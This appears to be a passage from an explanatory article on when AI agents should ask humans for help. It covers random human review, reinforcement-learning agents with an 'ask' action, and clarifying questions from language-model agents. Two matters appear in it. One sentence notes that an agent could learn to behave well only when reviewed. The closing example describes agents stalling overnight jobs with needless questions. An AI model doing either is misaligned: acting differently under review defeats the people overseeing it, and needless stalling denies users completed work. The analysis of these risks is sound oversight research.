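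Rare consultation also gives people time to think. If a system makes 10,000 decisions, a person with 1,000 minutes can review each one for six seconds or 1% of them for ten minutes each. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* gives the example of a system that buys any asset whose price it expects to rise by tomorrow. The asset might be frozen or the purchase might cause legal trouble, even though the rule sounds reasonable. A reviewer is more likely to notice such problems in ten minutes than in six seconds.

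A research project summary in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) presents optional human intervention as a compromise between letting systems act alone and having people control every decision, which becomes more limiting and expensive as AI improves.

Random consultation is poor protection against rare disasters. If a system makes one catastrophic decision in 10,000 and people review a random 1% of its decisions, there is a 99% chance that nobody reviews the catastrophic one. Random consultation works better as a check on another rule for when to ask for help. For example, a robot could ask whenever it seems to be at risk, and people could review a random sample of its other decisions to estimate how often it should have asked but didn't. The system should commit to each decision before learning whether a person will review it. Otherwise, it could learn to behave well only under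 review.

### What an unanswered request does to the agent

The simplest way to let an agent ask for help is to add "ask" to its list of actions, but this changes its behaviour even if nobody ever answers. An epsilon-greedy agent with four actions and an exploration rate of 0.2 tries each action at random on 5% of steps. Adding "ask" as a fifth action lowers this to 4%. The agent therefore keeps asking on 4% of steps even after it has learned that asking achieves nothing.

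In some tasks the damage is far worse. In Mountain Car, the agent gets a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the top of the hill. Suppose that asking gives a reward of 0, an unanswered request leaves the car where it was, and all value estimates start at zero. The estimates for the three driving actions soon become negative, but the estimate for "ask" stays at zero because its target is 0 plus the discounted value of asking again. The agent then asks on 85% of its decisions and may never reach the top. Giving requests the same −1 reward as other steps prevents this, but it doesn't prevent the wasted exploration.

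One fix is to mask the "ask" action, which means removing it from the list whenever nobody is available. The program has to do this when the agent explores, when it picks the highest-valued action, and when it updates its estimates. *UniIntervene++* does all three for types of automatic help that are temporarily unavailable. If the program skipped the masking during updates in Mountain Car, the agent could never choose "ask", but the estimate for "ask" would stay at zero and be the highest in every state. The target for every move that doesn't finish the task would then be −1 + 0 = −1, so the agent couldn't tell whether it was getting closer to the top.

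A second repair is to put the decision to ask in a separate module. The learner keeps its four original actions, and if no answer comes, the program executes the action the learner proposed. This isn't enough if the module's requests affect the learner's data. SPARQ reduces the learner's reward for each request, and Xue and colleagues' system records a reward of −1 for the step before each request. Either would change what the learner learns even if nobody replied. The designer can avoid this by applying the request penalty only to the module, and by penalizing the learner only after a person has confirmed the problem.

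The third repair is a fixed default when no one answers within a time limit. Going ahead with the proposed action keeps the agent close to the unassisted baseline. Stopping is safer near people but can leave the robot idle for hours. Waiting takes time with either default. A robot that makes 20 unanswered requests an hour and waits 30 seconds for each loses ten minutes of practice in that hour, so it learns less in an afternoon than the baseline, even if it learns as much from each step.

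| Repair | If nobody is available | If someone is listed as available but never replies |
|---|---|---|
| Mask the "ask" action | Same run, if the mask also covers the updates | The agent still wastes steps on asking |
| Separate asking module | Same run, if requests cause no delay and leave the learner's data alone | The same |
| Default of carrying on | Same actions, but with lost time | The same |
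| Default of stopping | The agent may do nothing | The same |

The repairs work best when combined in a separate module that can't request help when nobody is available and continues after a short wait if someone doesn't reply. The same-run results also require the module to have its own random number generator.

The decision rule should also account for the chance of a reply. In the earlier example, help during training gave a robot with a 50% chance of success a net gain of 3.5 minutes. If an unanswered request wastes one minute and a is the share of requests that people answer, asking is worthwhile when 3.5a > 1 − a, which means people must answer more than about 22% of requests. A module that tracks replies could stop asking when the share falls below this level, though it would need to send an occasional test request to find out whether people had returned.

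### Language models that can ask questions

Language-model agents can ask for help in ordinary words, as Claude Code does when it stops to clarify a task. Anthropic's figures show how often it does this, but because they come from everyday use, they don't show how much the answers helped or how well the same agent would have done if it couldn't ask.

Silent-human equivalence is harder to achieve with these agents. Developers usually offer the option as a tool and describe it in the model's instructions. Because the description is part of the model's input, it can change the output even on tasks where the model asks nothing. Removing the tool and its description when the user is away prevents this, but does not undo the effects of training. A model trained with a simulated user who always answers will have different weights from one trained without a simulated user.

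The practical test is to compare three versions of the agent on the same tasks: one trained without the option to ask for help, one whose questions get answers, and one whose questions don't. Suppose the first completes 60 of 100 overnight jobs. The third stops to ask about 30 jobs, 15 of which the first would have completed by making a sensible assumption. If the two are otherwise equally capable, the third finishes only 45 jobs by morning. If it instead made an assumption by default, recorded it and carried on, it could finish those 15 jobs too, but it would also act on some wrong assumptions that a reply would have prevented.
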